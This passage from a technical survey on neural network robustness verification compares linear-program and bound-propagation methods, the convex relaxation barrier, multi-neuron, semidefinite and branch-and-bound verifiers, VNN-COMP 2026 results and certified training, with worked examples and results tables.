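| MNIST MLP-[9]-500 | ADV | 20.77 | 21.99 | 28.50 | 129.45 | 4.5 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-SMALL | NOR | 7.48 | 7.86 | 8.46 | 20.13 | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-SMALL | ADV | 24.33 | 26.53 | 27.59 | 37.90 | 1.4 |
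| CIFAR-10 CNN-SMALL | LPD | 67.34 | 72.27 | 77.84 | 157.01 | 2.0 |

The full LP raises the mean radius over the fast bound by about 5 to 43% across all the trained MNIST networks and by about 8 to 22% on CIFAR-10. Salman and colleagues conclude that even the tightest linear program falls far short of closing the gap to the attack. They report a gap of a factor of 1.5 to 5 for MNIST networks with NOR or ADV training. That range fits the full LP, but the fast bound's gap exceeds a factor of 6 on the deepest of these networks.

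The experiment could not measure the smallest gains precisely. To save time, the search with linear programs stopped at a tolerance of 5% of the fast bound's radius. In many rows, such as MNIST CNN-SMALL with ADV training, the last-layer LP's mean radius is exactly 1.05 times the fast bound's, which is one step of the search, so the real gain could be somewhat larger. On one CIFAR-10 network with random weights, the last-layer LP has a smaller mean radius than the fast bound, 8.52 against 8.93, which would be impossible with an accurate search.

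### How training changes the gap

The fast bound exceeds the true error by at least 37 percentage points on ADV-MLP-B but by 3.9 points on LPD-MLP-B, although the two networks have the same architecture, similar accuracy and the same $\varepsilon$ of 0.1. The LPD network is also actually more robust, with an exact worst-case error of 14.45%, compared with at least 16.25% for the ADV network.

The training losses explain much of this. Unstable neurons lower the dual bound $J$, so training that raises $J$ makes neurons stable or reduces their influence on the margin. Both changes make the bound more accurate. The term $\varepsilon\|\hat\nu^{(0)}\|_1$ also penalises sensitivity to individual pixels. Wong and Kolter credit it for the sparse filters in their robust MNIST network, some of which contain only zeros. Adversarial training reduces the loss at the inputs an attack finds, and that loss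 does not depend on pre-activation bounds. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) cites several other studies where training for certified robustness produced fewer unstable neurons and tighter output bounds.

The running times of the exact solver, MILP, fit this explanation. It finished within its one-hour limit for the LPD networks but not for the NOR and ADV networks, as we would expect if the LPD networks have fewer unstable neurons to split. The linear programs, by contrast, took longer on robustly trained networks. Salman and colleagues suggest this is because their code did not simplify the program for stable neurons.

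Training also changes which source of looseness matters most. On LPD-MLP-B, the full LP removes 28% of the fast bound's excess error at $\varepsilon=0.1$, 78% at 0.2 and 95% at 0.3. At the two larger radii, the triangles are nearly exact, and most of the remaining looseness comes from the fast method's slopes and hidden-layer bounds. Solving linear programs is therefore most useful on networks whose training has already made the fast bound fairly tight. However, the networks for radii 0.2 and 0.3 misclassify 16% and 39% of images without any attack.

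Adversarial training also raises certified radii, though less reliably. In a separate test, Weng and colleagues trained the 3×[1024] and 4×[1024] networks against attacks with $\varepsilon=0.3$. For randomly chosen rival classes, Fast-Lin's radius rose from 0.022 to 0.173 on the first network and from 0.008 to 0.112 on the second. They call these bounds close to the desired 0.3, but the radii are only 58% and 37% of that target. Without attack results for these networks, we can't tell how much of the increase comes from greater robustness and how much from a tighter bound.

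For every MNIST architecture that had a version trained with the dual bound (LPD), that version had the smallest median gap between the full LP and the attack. On CIFAR-10, this was true of only one architecture in four. LPD training still increased the certified radius of CNN-SMALL ninefold, from 0.0075 to 0.067, but the attack's radius grew almost as much. These comparisons are rough because they use only ten images per network.

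### Newer solvers and hardware

The speed ratios from 2018 are for one processor core. GPUs speed up Fast-Lin's matrix products greatly but the usual linear programming solvers much less, though this has started to change. *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025) describes PDLP, a general-purpose solver whose GPU versions perform well. It uses a first-order method, which improves its solution through many gradient-based steps that each take little computation. Rerunning the 2018 comparison on a GPU would therefore speed up both Fast-Lin and the linear programs, and the new ratios can't be inferred from the old ones.

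Current verifiers still use exact solvers on small networks. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), the verifier α,β-CROWN combines linear bounds computed on GPUs with branch and bound. For smaller networks, it also uses mixed-integer programming, with hidden-layer bounds from α-CROWN.

*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (November 2026) tests several methods with $\ell_2$ balls on networks from earlier work, including that of Salman and colleagues. The table shows the share of images that each method certified on three small convolutional networks and the average time per image. The paper's new method tracks how the pre-activations in a layer vary together, instead of giving each neuron a separate range. Methods with branch and bound had a limit of 150 seconds per image.

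| Method | MNIST, normal training, $\varepsilon=0.15$ | MNIST, adversarial training, $\varepsilon=0.25$ | CIFAR-10, normal training, $\varepsilon=8/255$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN | 3% (2.3 s) | 0% (2.5 s) | 5% (2.3 s) |
| β-CROWN, with branch and bound | 29.5% (109 s) | 2.5% (147 s) | 24% (105 s) |
| New method | 69% (10.1 s) | 90.5% (4.4 s) | 51.5% (21.1 s) |
| New method, with branch and bound | 86.5% (26.7 s) | 96.5% (7.0 s) | 61.5% (40.3 s) |
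| Upper limit from a PGD attack | 98% | 98.5% | 75.5% |

α-CROWN certifies almost nothing here, even with optimised slopes. The comparison includes no linear-program solver, so it does not show how many more images the full LP would certify. But the new method's results prove that most of these images are safe, so α-CROWN's failures come mainly from loose bounds. On the adversarially trained MNIST network, the new method certifies 90.5% of the images in under five seconds each, while β-CROWN certifies 2.5% and takes more than thirty times as long.

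## The limit shared by all neuron-by-neuron relaxations

Salman and colleagues used 22 CPU-years to solve linear programs that closed only part of the gap between certified and true robustness. They also proved that a method that relaxes each neuron separately, over the neuron's own pre-activation range, can't do better than the triangle relaxation, so no better algorithm of this kind could have closed the rest of the gap. They call this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

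### Duality does not get past the triangles

The framework covers every relaxation that replaces a neuron's equation $\phi=\sigma(z)$ with

$$\underline\sigma(z)\le\phi\le\overline\sigma(z)\qquad\text{for } l\le z\le u,$$

where the lower function is convex, the upper one is concave, and the affine layers stay exact. For a ReLU, the tightest such pair is the triangle.

By Theorem 4.1, the relaxed problem and its Lagrangian dual have the same optimal value if both bounding functions have a finite Lipschitz constant on $[l,u]$. The triangle meets this condition because its sides have slopes between 0 and 1. With an $\ell_\infty$ ball, the triangle's case already follows from linear programming duality, and the theorem extends the result to curved activation functions. The best bound a dual method can give therefore equals the relaxation's optimal value.

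Theorem 4.2 shows that the dual of the original problem, with the exact ReLU equations, has the same optimal value as the dual of the tightest layer-wise relaxation. Skipping the relaxation and taking the dual of the exact problem therefore doesn't improve the bound. The theorem assumes that each layer is non-interactive, meaning that no two of its outputs depend on the same pre-activation. ReLU layers satisfy this, as does max pooling over separate windows.

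The reason is that multipliers split the problem into one problem per neuron. Each minimises a linear function of $z$ and $\phi$ over the ReLU's graph, and replacing the graph with its convex hull, the triangle, leaves each minimum unchanged.

For $h=2.5-\sigma(z_1)-\sigma(z_2)$, with $z_1=x_1+x_2$ and $z_2=x_1-x_2$ on the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 1, the best multiplier on each pre-activation equation is $\tfrac12$. The dual of the exact problem is then

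$$2.5+\min_{|z_1|\le 2}\bigl[\tfrac{z_1}{2}-\sigma(z_1)\bigr]+\min_{|z_2|\le 2}\bigl[\tfrac{z_2}{2}-\sigma(z_2)\bigr]+\min_{x}\,[-x_1]=2.5-1-1-1=-0.5,$$

the same value as the triangle linear program, although no ReLU has been relaxed.

The limit applies to Fast-Lin, DeepZ, CROWN, DeepPoly, Wong and Kolter's method, α-CROWN and both versions of the linear program. It holds for given pre-activation bounds, so a complete verifier can still raise it by supplying tighter bounds. It does not cover exact verifiers, semidefinite relaxations, relaxations that treat an affine layer and its ReLUs together, or methods based on local Lipschitz constants, such as Fast-Lip.

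### Why the triangles fail on $h$

Each triangle in $h$ is as small as possible, but the linear program still gives $-0.5$ instead of 0.5 because at $x=(1,0)$ it puts both neurons at $(1,1.5)$ on their upper lines.

A point on the upper line is a weighted average of the line's two ends. For example, $(1,1.5)$ is three quarters of $(2,2)$ and one quarter of $(-2,0)$. For the first neuron alone, actual inputs can produce such an average. But the pre-activations satisfy $|z_1|+|z_2|\le 2$, so when $z_1$ is at either end of its range, $z_2$ is 0 and the second neuron outputs 0. Therefore no average of actual inputs puts both neurons on their upper lines. The linear program contains this inequality because its affine constraints are exact, but the triangles were drawn without it.

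Salman and colleagues list three sources of looseness in an appendix:

- The relaxation treats a layer's pre-activations as a box, which loses correlations between them.
- The pre-activation bounds are computed recursively, so a loose bound in an early layer loosens every later one.
- Each unstable neuron adds some error of its own.

The whole loss of 1 for $h$ comes from relaxing two unstable neurons as if their ranges were independent. The recursion adds nothing to this loss, because the only hidden layer of $h$ has exact pre-activation bounds.

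### Keeping track of a neuron's inputs

The triangle depends on a neuron's inputs only through their weighted sum. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) relaxes the ReLU jointly with the affine function before it. This relaxation still handles one neuron at a time, but its upper bounds depend on the individual inputs.

Suppose that each input $x_i$ lies in a known interval. Let $s_i$ be the end of the interval where $w_ix_i$ is smallest and $t_i$ the end where it is largest. For a set $I$ of inputs, let $y_I$ be the pre-activation when every input in $I$ is at $s_i$ and every other input is at $t_i$. The convex hull consists of the two usual lower bounds and the inequalities

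$$\phi\ \le\ y_I\,\frac{x_j-s_j}{t_j-s_j}+\sum_{i\in I}w_i\,(x_i-s_i),$$

one for every set $I$ with $y_I\ge 0$ and every further input $j$ that would make the pre-activation negative if it joined the set.

For the first neuron in $h$, this gives $\phi_1\le 1+x_1$ and $\phi_1\le 1+x_2$, whose average is the old chord. For the second, it gives $\phi_2\le 1+x_1$ and $\phi_2\le 1-x_2$. Adding $\phi_1\le 1+x_2$ and $\phi_2\le 1-x_2$ gives $\phi_1+\phi_2\le 2$, so $h\ge 0.5$, and this bound is exact.

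A neuron with 100 inputs can have about $5\times10^{30}$ of these inequalities. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues show how to find the most violated one at any point in linear time, so an algorithm doesn't have to list them all. Their OptC2V solves the triangle linear program, adds the most violated inequality for each neuron and solves again, for three rounds. FastC2V doesn't use a solver. It runs a backward pass, reconstructs the worst point and replaces each neuron's upper line with a violated inequality, if there is one.

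In their tests, FastC2V certified more images than the full LP on six of seven networks and took less time on all seven. It therefore passes the barrier in practice as well as in theory. They report that OptC2V takes about 1.2 to 2.7 times as long as the full LP, but their timings give a factor of 4.1 on the larger MNIST convolutional network.

### Constraints on several neurons

This relaxation still models a layer's inputs as a box and relaxes each neuron separately. For example, the margin $1.5+x_1-\phi_1-\phi_2$, in which always-on neurons carry $x_1$ forward, has a true minimum of 0.5. But at $x=(0,0)$, the new inequalities allow $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ to both equal 1. This gives a margin of $-0.5$, which is no better than the bound from the triangles.

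A constraint on both neurons removes the error. On the region $|z_1|+|z_2|\le 2$,

$$\phi_1+\phi_2\le 1+\frac{z_1+z_2}{2}.$$

The left side is convex and the right side is affine, so checking the region's four corners is enough. Since $(z_1+z_2)/2=x_1$, the margin is at least 0.5. The same constraint gives the exact bound on $h$.

The k-ReLU relaxation, used in the verifier kPoly, generates constraints of this kind for groups of up to $k$ unstable neurons. It can still be imprecise, as Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) show in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* with the function $\max(x_1,x_2)=x_2+\sigma(x_1-x_2)$ on $[0,1]^2$. Only one neuron is unstable, so k-ReLU has nothing to group it with and reduces to the triangle relaxation. Including the inputs in the constraints allows $\sigma(x_1-x_2)\le 1-x_2$, which gives the exact upper bound of 1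 on the function.

| Relaxation | Lower bound on $h$ | Lower bound on $1.5+x_1-\phi_1-\phi_2$ | Upper bound on $\max(x_1,x_2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangles | $-0.5$ | $-0.5$ | 1.5 |
| All inputs of one neuron | 0.5 | $-0.5$ | 1 |
| Groups of unstable neurons | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Exact value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Computing joint constraints for every neuron is slow. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* generates them only for a small subset, chosen with the rules that branch-and-bound verifiers use to decide which neuron to split. On fully connected MNIST networks, the verifier Marabou solved 49% more queries with this method than in its standard version, with 17% less running time.

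Larger groups don't fully remove the barrier. Mao and colleagues prove that even the exact convex hull of each whole layer can give an arbitrarily loose bound. In their example, the first layer's output $(u_1,u_2)$ can be $(2,0)$ or $(0,2)$ but never $(1,1)$. Any convex set that contains the first two points also contains their midpoint, $(1,1)$. The rest of the network computes $|u_1-1|+|u_2-1|$, whose true minimum is 1, but the relaxation gives a lower bound of at most 0 because it includes $(1,1)$.

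Relaxing several consecutive layers together also fails if the method covers only a fixed fraction of the network's depth, because inserting enough layers that copy their input separates the two halves of the example again. A convex relaxation that is exact for every network has to take the convex hull of the whole network at once, which is as hard as the original problem.

### Semidefinite relaxations

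A semidefinite relaxation constrains products of neuron values. Let $u=\sigma(z)$ and $v=\sigma(-z)$, so that $z=u-v$ and $uv=0$. The relaxation replaces products such as $u^2$ and $v^2$ with new variables, arranged in a matrix. For actual neuron values, this matrix is a vector multiplied by its own transpose, so it has no negative eigenvalues. The relaxation requires only that the matrix have no negative eigenvalues, which is a convex constraint. When the matrix also contains products of different neurons, this constraint links their values.

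For a layer of $n$ neurons, the matrix has about $n^2$ entries, and the solving time grows roughly as $n^3$. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes such methods as impractical above 10,000 neurons. Salman and colleagues point out that the triangle relaxation can be tighter than these methods when a layer has only one neuron.

SDP-CROWN uses the semidefinite relaxation to derive a better linear bound, which adds one parameter per layer instead of $n^2$. It targets $\ell_2$ balls, where the usual lines are loose because they hold on the whole box around the ball. A corner of that box is $\sqrt n$ times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. If the pre-activations lie in an $\ell_2$ ball of radius $\rho$ around 0, then for any slopes $g$,

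$$c^\top\sigma(z)\ \ge\ g^\top z-\rho\,\bigl\|\min\{c-g,\,g,\,0\}\bigr\|_2 .$$

With the slopes of the usual relaxation, the standard constant contains the $\ell_1$ norm instead of the $\ell_2$ norm, and the $\ell_1$ norm can be up to $\sqrt n$ times as large.

The formula is exact for $h$ on an $\ell_2$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$. The first layer rotates this ball and stretches it by $\sqrt2$, so $\rho=\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$. Fast-Lin's slopes are $g=(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$, and the constant is $-\sqrt2\,\varepsilon\cdot\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}=-\varepsilon$. The linear term is $-x_1$, which is at least $-\varepsilon$. The bound is therefore $2.5-2\varepsilon$, which is the true minimum. Fast-Lin gives $2.5-2.41\,\varepsilon$.

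On a CIFAR-10 network with about 65,000 neurons, SDP-CROWN certified 63.5% of images, taking 73 seconds per image, while α-CROWN certified 2.5%. An attack showed that at most 72.5% could be certified. Chiu and colleagues had trained their networks to have small Lipschitz constants, which made certification easier for some methods. Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants was enough to certify 47.5%.

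The SDP-CROWN paper also states that SDP-CROWN approaches the tightness of full semidefinite methods. The two could be compared on only one network, a small fully connected one for MNIST. There the full LP certified 9% of images, SDP-CROWN 32.5%, and the full semidefinite relaxation 53%, with an upper limit of 54%. SDP-CROWN took 2.5 seconds per image, and the full semidefinite relaxation took 0.3 hours.

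### Splitting unstable neurons

Branch and bound keeps the triangles but uses them for fewer neurons. It splits an unstable neuron into an on case and an off case and bounds each separately. The ReLU is affine in each case, so the neuron no longer needs a triangle. The lower bound on the margin is the smaller of the two results.

Splitting one neuron of $h$ is not enough. If the first neuron is off, then $\phi_1=0$ and the second neuron's chord gives

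$$h\ge 1.5-\frac{x_1-x_2}{2}\ge 0.5 .$$

If it is on, then $\phi_1=x_1+x_2$ and

$$h\ge 1.5-1.5\,x_1-0.5\,x_2\ge -0.5,$$

with the minimum at $(1,1)$. The second neuron still has the range $[-2,2]$ in this case, so its chord hasn't moved. Splitting it as well leaves $2.5-2x_1$ if it is on and $2.5-x_1-x_2$ if it is off, and both are at least 0.5. Three subproblems therefore prove the exact bound, one fewer than checking every combination.

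The number of subproblems depends on which neuron the verifier splits first. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, choose this neuron by looking at the input that minimises the current linear bound. For $h$, that input is $(1,-1)$. The first neuron's chord is 1 above its ReLU there, while the second neuron's chord touches its ReLU, so splitting the first removes more of the error. They obtain the input directly from the signs of the bound's coefficients. Solving a linear program would locate the relaxation's worst point more accurately, but they reject this because CPU solvers are too slow for the thousands of subproblems that a GPU handles.

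On a subproblem, a fast backward pass still minimises over the whole ball, including inputs that belong to other cases, which can make the bound loose. *Beta-CROWN* addresses this with a multiplier $\beta\ge 0$ for each split neuron. It adds $-\beta z$ for a neuron fixed on and $+\beta z$ for one fixed off. These terms are never positive within the subproblem, so the bound is valid for every $\beta$, and gradient ascent can tune $\beta$ together with the lower slopes.

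The margin $g=0.5+\sigma(z_1)+\sigma(z_2)$ shows why this matters. With both neurons fixed on, $g=0.5+2x_1$, and the minimum over the whole ball is $-1.5$, at inputs where neither neuron is on. Setting both multipliers to 1 gives

$$0.5+2x_1-(x_1+x_2)-(x_1-x_2)=0.5,$$

which is exact. The multipliers also expose cases that no input satisfies. If one neuron requires $x_1\ge 0.5$ and another requires $x_1\le 0$, equal multipliers add $0.5\,\beta$ to the bound, which then grows without limit.

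For fixed pre-activation bounds, β-CROWN with the best slopes and multipliers reaches the value of the linear program with the split constraints. Branch and bound with β-CROWN is complete. It is not complete if the backward pass omits the multipliers, because that pass can fail even after every neuron has been split, as it does on $g$.

The gain comes mostly from speed. On the smallest of three CIFAR-10 benchmark networks, a branch-and-bound verifier using linear programs averaged 2,368 seconds per problem and timed out on 36% of problems. β-CROWN with the same splitting rule averaged 226 seconds and timed out on 6%. It examined about 500 times as many subproblems, so it spent far less time on each. A better splitting rule reduced the average to 118 seconds.

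The search also works as an incomplete method if it is stopped early. The next table gives the share of 1,000 test images that each method certified and the average seconds per image. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues ran the full LP and FastC2V, and the other figures come from *Beta-CROWN*. PRIMA is a later multi-neuron verifier.

| Method | MNIST, fully connected 5×200 | MNIST, small convolutional | CIFAR-10, small convolutional |
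|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN/DeepPoly | 29.2% (2.4 s) | 15.8% (3 s) | 35.9% (4 s) |
| Full LP | 34.4% (218 s) | 24.2% (23 s) | 37.3% (38 s) |
| FastC2V | 47.7% (25 s) | 27.4% (5 s) | 39.0% (15 s) |
| OptC2V | 60.1% (403 s) | 43.6% (55 s) | 39.8% (105 s) |
| kPoly | 57.4% (187 s) | 34.7% (477 s) | 39.9% (86 s) |
| PRIMA | 69.0% (224 s) | 59.8% (42 s) | 44.6% (13 s) |
| β-CROWN | 77.4% (86 s) | 72.7% (7 s) | 46.3% (7 s) |
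| Upper limit from an attack | 90.1% | 73.2% | 48.1% |

The times are not directly comparable because β-CROWN ran on a GPU and the full LP ran on a CPU. On the fully connected network, mixed-integer programming also tightened some of β-CROWN's hidden-layer bounds before the search began. β-CROWN certified more images than SDP-FO, a semidefinite verifier, on all seven networks tested. On one MNIST network, β-CROWN certified 70.5% of images at 21 seconds per image, while SDP-FO certified 43.4% at more than 20 hours per image.

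Splitting works less well when a ball makes too many neurons unstable. On the 65,000-neuron network with $\ell_2$ balls, β-CROWN took 289 seconds per image and certified 5% of images, only 2.5 percentage points more than α-CROWN without splitting.

Mao and colleagues prove that branch and bound with the exact hull of each layer never needs more subproblems in the worst case than it does with a single-neuron relaxation, and sometimes needs exponentially fewer. For $h$, the joint constraint on the two neurons makes splitting unnecessary. The verifier α,β-CROWN adds cutting planes, which are linear constraints that can involve several neurons, contrary to Mao and colleagues' statement that all existing branch-and-bound methods bound their subproblems with single-neuron relaxations. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, α,β-CROWN took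 first place among 13 tools in July 2026.

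## Which method is efficient for which task

Certifying a network usually means choosing between a backward pass and a linear programming solver. The better choice depends on the problem's size and whether the network is still in training.

### Certifying a fixed network

The table shows what determines the cost of certifying one prediction at one radius.

| | Fast-Lin or dual network, fixed slope | Optimised slopes (α-CROWN) | Last-layer LP | Full LP |
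|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each extra rival class | One more row of coefficients | Its own search for slopes | One more program | One more program |
| Hidden-layer bounds | One pass per input coordinate and per unstable neuron | Similar work at every step of the search | Supplied by a fast method | Two programs per unstable neuron |
| Larger input | More passes | More passes | More variables | More variables in every program |
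| $\ell_2$ ball | A different final norm | A different final norm | A quadratic constraint | A quadratic constraint in every program |
| More layers | More and longer passes | More and longer passes | A larger program | More and larger programs, one layer after another |
| Usual hardware | GPU | GPU | CPU | CPU |

The methods differ most clearly in how their computation grows with the number of classes. With $K$ classes, Fast-Lin stacks the $K-1$ margins as the rows of one matrix and propagates that matrix back through the network, using the same slopes for every rival class. On the seven-layer network with 1,024 neurons per layer, nine rival classes add about 57 million multiplications to the 16 billion for the hidden layers, or 0.4%.

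A solver needs a separate linear program for each rival class because the relaxation's worst point differs between classes. The programs share all their constraints and differ only in the objective, so a simplex solver can start each one from the previous solution, but it still has to find a new optimum. An image from Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, requires 199 programs.

The full LP only has to solve two programs for each hidden neuron that a fast method has not already proved stable. The relaxation treats stable neurons exactly, so narrowing their bounds would not change the margins. This saves the most work on robustly trained networks, which tend to have few unstable neurons.

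Wong and Kolter's Algorithm 1 needs less computation when the input has fewer dimensions, and the bounds can also be tighter. Le and colleagues certify a network that decodes images sent over a wireless channel, where an error in estimating the channel rotates every received symbol by the same angle. Describing this rotation with two coordinates, instead of giving each symbol its own interval, lowered the median certified error bound by up to 41%.

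### When an exact linear program is worth solving

Solving a linear program (LP) exactly can help when a fast bound narrowly fails. With the same hidden-layer bounds, the LP's value is never below the fast bound, so there is no need to solve it for rival classes that the fast bound has already certified. If only one of nine rival classes remains, the last-layer method solves one LP instead of nine. It is most likely to succeed on a network whose training has already made the bounds tight.

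A solver is also useful when the inputs satisfy extra linear constraints, such as a limit on the difference between two sensor readings, because these can be added directly to the problem it solves. Fast-Lin's closed formula applies only to a norm ball. Mixed-integer programming can be used on small networks, but Akinwande and colleagues note that it does not scale to large ones.

For most other certification tasks, optimising the slopes on a GPU is the better first choice. It can give tighter bounds than the last-layer LP by improving the hidden-layer bounds, and it can bound many margins at once.

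Faster solvers could narrow this advantage. *Enforcing convex constraints in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) explains that classical exact solvers mostly run on CPUs because GPUs do not easily speed up their sparse matrix computations. First-order solvers such as PDLP suit GPUs better. *cuPDLPx* (Lu, Peng and Yang, 2025) reports a first-order solver that runs 7.1 to 8.4 times as fast as an earlier GPU solver on standard benchmark linear programs. *H-PDLP* (Lu and Tang, 2026) presents another that can also prove that a program has no solution. A branch-and-bound verifier could use such a proof to discard a combination of on and off neurons that no input produces.

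These are general-purpose solvers, and their speedups on standard benchmarks don't show how they would perform on network verification. *B$^3$-PWL* (2026), which solves batches of linear programs on a GPU for a different optimisation problem, notes that GPU branch and bound has succeeded in network verification through bound propagation. The use of GPU branch and bound with exact linear programs remains more limited.

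A first-order solver also stops at an approximate solution, whose multipliers may slightly violate the dual constraints, so the value it reports is not a proven bound. For the network's linear program, we can easily get a valid bound by computing lower slopes from the multipliers, moving any slope outside $[0,1]$ to the nearer end, and running one backward pass. But α-CROWN, which is designed for this problem, already takes gradient steps on the same dual and gives a valid bound at every step. A general solver would have to outperform it to be worth using.

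### What the leading verifiers use

The annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, runs tools on cloud machines of equal cost. The July 2026 regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, each asking whether a network satisfies a property. A correct answer earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 150. The organisers then scaled the scores so that the best tool on each benchmark received 100. These are results from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*:

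| Place | Tool | Score | Properties proved | Main methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | Optimised linear bounds, branch and bound, cutting planes |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | Optimised linear bounds, zonotopes, branch and bound |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | Zonotopes, splitting of inputs or neurons |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | Bounds combined with clause learning from logic solvers |
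| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | Star sets |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | CROWN, then α-CROWN, without splitting |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | Star sets and linear programs |

A star set represents a layer's possible values as a linear image of a region defined by linear constraints. Finding a neuron's exact range over the set requires solving linear programs.

The competition report concludes that the best tools combine linear bound propagation on GPUs with branch and bound. Among the leading tools, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck also use mixed-integer programming solvers, and NeuralSAT solves linear programs with Gurobi. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with the coding tool Claude Code, which suggests that these methods have become much easier to implement.

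SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal baseline built by Konstantin Kaulen, uses fast bounds without splitting and ran on a machine without a GPU. Its attack found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but SuperSimple proved only 27% as many properties. This comparison understates how much the fast bounds can prove, because the creators of several benchmarks had removed instances that plain CROWN could prove.

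### Training with the dual bound

Certifying a trained network requires computing the bound once per image, but training a network to improve the bound requires computing it for every image in every pass through the data. Wong and Kolter therefore needed a bound that was differentiable and fast to compute. Their Theorem 2 turns the margin bounds into a bound on the training loss.

Let $y$ be the correct class and $J_j$ the lower bound on the margin against rival $j$, with $J_y=0$. The theorem requires a loss that does not change when every score rises by the same amount and never falls when a rival's score rises. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, has both properties. Subtracting the correct class's score from every score leaves the loss unchanged and turns each rival's score into the negative of its margin. That number is at most $-J_j$ throughout the ball, so replacing it with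 $-J_j$ cannot lower the loss:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\bigl(f(x_0+\delta),y\bigr)\ \le\ L(-J,y).$$

For cross-entropy, the right side is

$$\log\Bigl(1+\sum_{j\ne y}e^{-J_j}\Bigr).$$

In the running example at $\varepsilon=1$, the dual network gives $J=-0.5$ for both margins, so the robust loss is 1.46, while the true worst loss is 0.52. Even the exact minimum margins, both 0.5, would give 0.79, because the robust loss adds up each rival's worst case as if they all occurred at the same input, but $g$ and $h$ reach their minimums at different inputs.

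Wong and Kolter minimised this loss over the training images. The table compares their robustly trained networks with normally trained ones. HAR is the activity recognition dataset, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| Dataset | $\varepsilon$ | Test error, normal training | Test error, robust training | Error under PGD attack, robust training | Robust error bound, robust training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
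| MNIST | 0.1 | 1.07% | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 9.36% | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
| HAR | 0.05 | 4.95% | 7.80% | 21.52% | 21.90% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 16.01% | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% |

On the normally trained MNIST network, the bound certified no images, and the PGD attack caused 81.68% error. Robust training thus made the network both more resistant to attack and easier to certify, though it raised the error on unaltered images in every row.

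Training the MNIST network for 100 passes through the data took about five hours on one Titan X GPU. Wong and Kolter estimated that this was two to three orders of magnitude longer than ordinary training, but solving exact linear programs would have been far slower. The last-layer LP requires nine programs for each of the 60,000 training images, or 54 million over 100 passes. At seven seconds each, the average in Salman and colleagues' experiments, they would take about 12 CPU-years. Zhu and colleagues point out that training would also require differentiating through the solver, which takes even more computation.

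### Random projections

*Scaling Provable Adversarial Defenses* (Wong, Schmidt, Metzen and Kolter, 2018) develops an earlier suggestion to use random projections, which avoid a separate pass for every input coordinate and unstable neuron. According to Zhu and colleagues, the paper also extends Wong and Kolter's method to networks with skip connections and nonlinear functions other than ReLU.

An $\ell_\infty$ ball requires the passes over input coordinates to compute the $\ell_1$ norms of the columns of $V_0$. We can estimate these norms without the full matrix by using random vectors. If the entries of $r$ are independent standard Cauchy variables, then for any vector $v$, the product $r^\top v$ has a Cauchy distribution with scale $\|v\|_1$, so the median of $|r^\top v|$ over many draws of $r$ estimates the norm.

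One pass of a random vector $r$ through the linear network gives the products for every neuron in a layer. With 100 random vectors, an MNIST image takes 100 passes instead of 784, and the estimate is typically off by about 16%. The sums over unstable neurons also reduce to $\ell_1$ norms, because $[y]_+=(y+|y|)/2$. The number of passes then no longer grows with the input size or the number of unstable neurons.

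An estimate can fall below the true norm, so a bound computed from it is not a proof. An estimate is acceptable during training because the loss is only used to update the weights, but certifying the finished network requires the exact norm.

### Why looser bounds often train better networks

Interval arithmetic is a simpler way to speed up training. Boopathy and colleagues estimate that interval training takes about three times as much computation as ordinary training, because each step needs two extra forward passes, and that methods based on the convex outer bound take more than 100 times as much. CROWN-IBP, which uses intervals for the hidden layers and a CROWN backward pass for the output, takes about 27 times as much computation as ordinary training.

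Interval training also often certifies more images, although interval bounds are much looser on ordinary networks. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) summarises two explanations for this from earlier work.

Jovanović and colleagues attribute the effect to optimisation, since tighter relaxations can make the loss discontinuous and harder to minimise. CROWN's area rule can cause such a discontinuity. Suppose we add the same number $s$ to both pre-activations in the margin $g$, still at $\varepsilon=1$. If $s$ is slightly negative, CROWN uses slope 0 and gives a bound of 0.5. At $s=0$, it switches to slope 1, and the bound drops to $-1.5$. The gradient just below zero does not reflect this drop. The interval bound stays at 0.5 on both sides.

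Fast-Lin's bound doesn't jump here, but it depends on the weights in a more complicated way than an interval bound does. Each chord slope $u/(u-l)$ is a ratio of two numbers that depend on all the earlier weights, and the bound for a deep network multiplies many of these ratios together. Between changes of sign, an interval bound involves only sums and products of the weights.

The other explanation is that interval training changes the network so that interval arithmetic becomes accurate on it. Propagation tightness measures this by comparing the interval box with the smallest box that contains the network's true outputs. Melis and colleagues report that interval training improves this measure and that training with other relaxations does not. How loose a relaxation is on ordinary networks therefore doesn't predict how well it will work in training. But keeping intervals tight also restricts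 what the network can learn, which lowers its accuracy on unaltered images.

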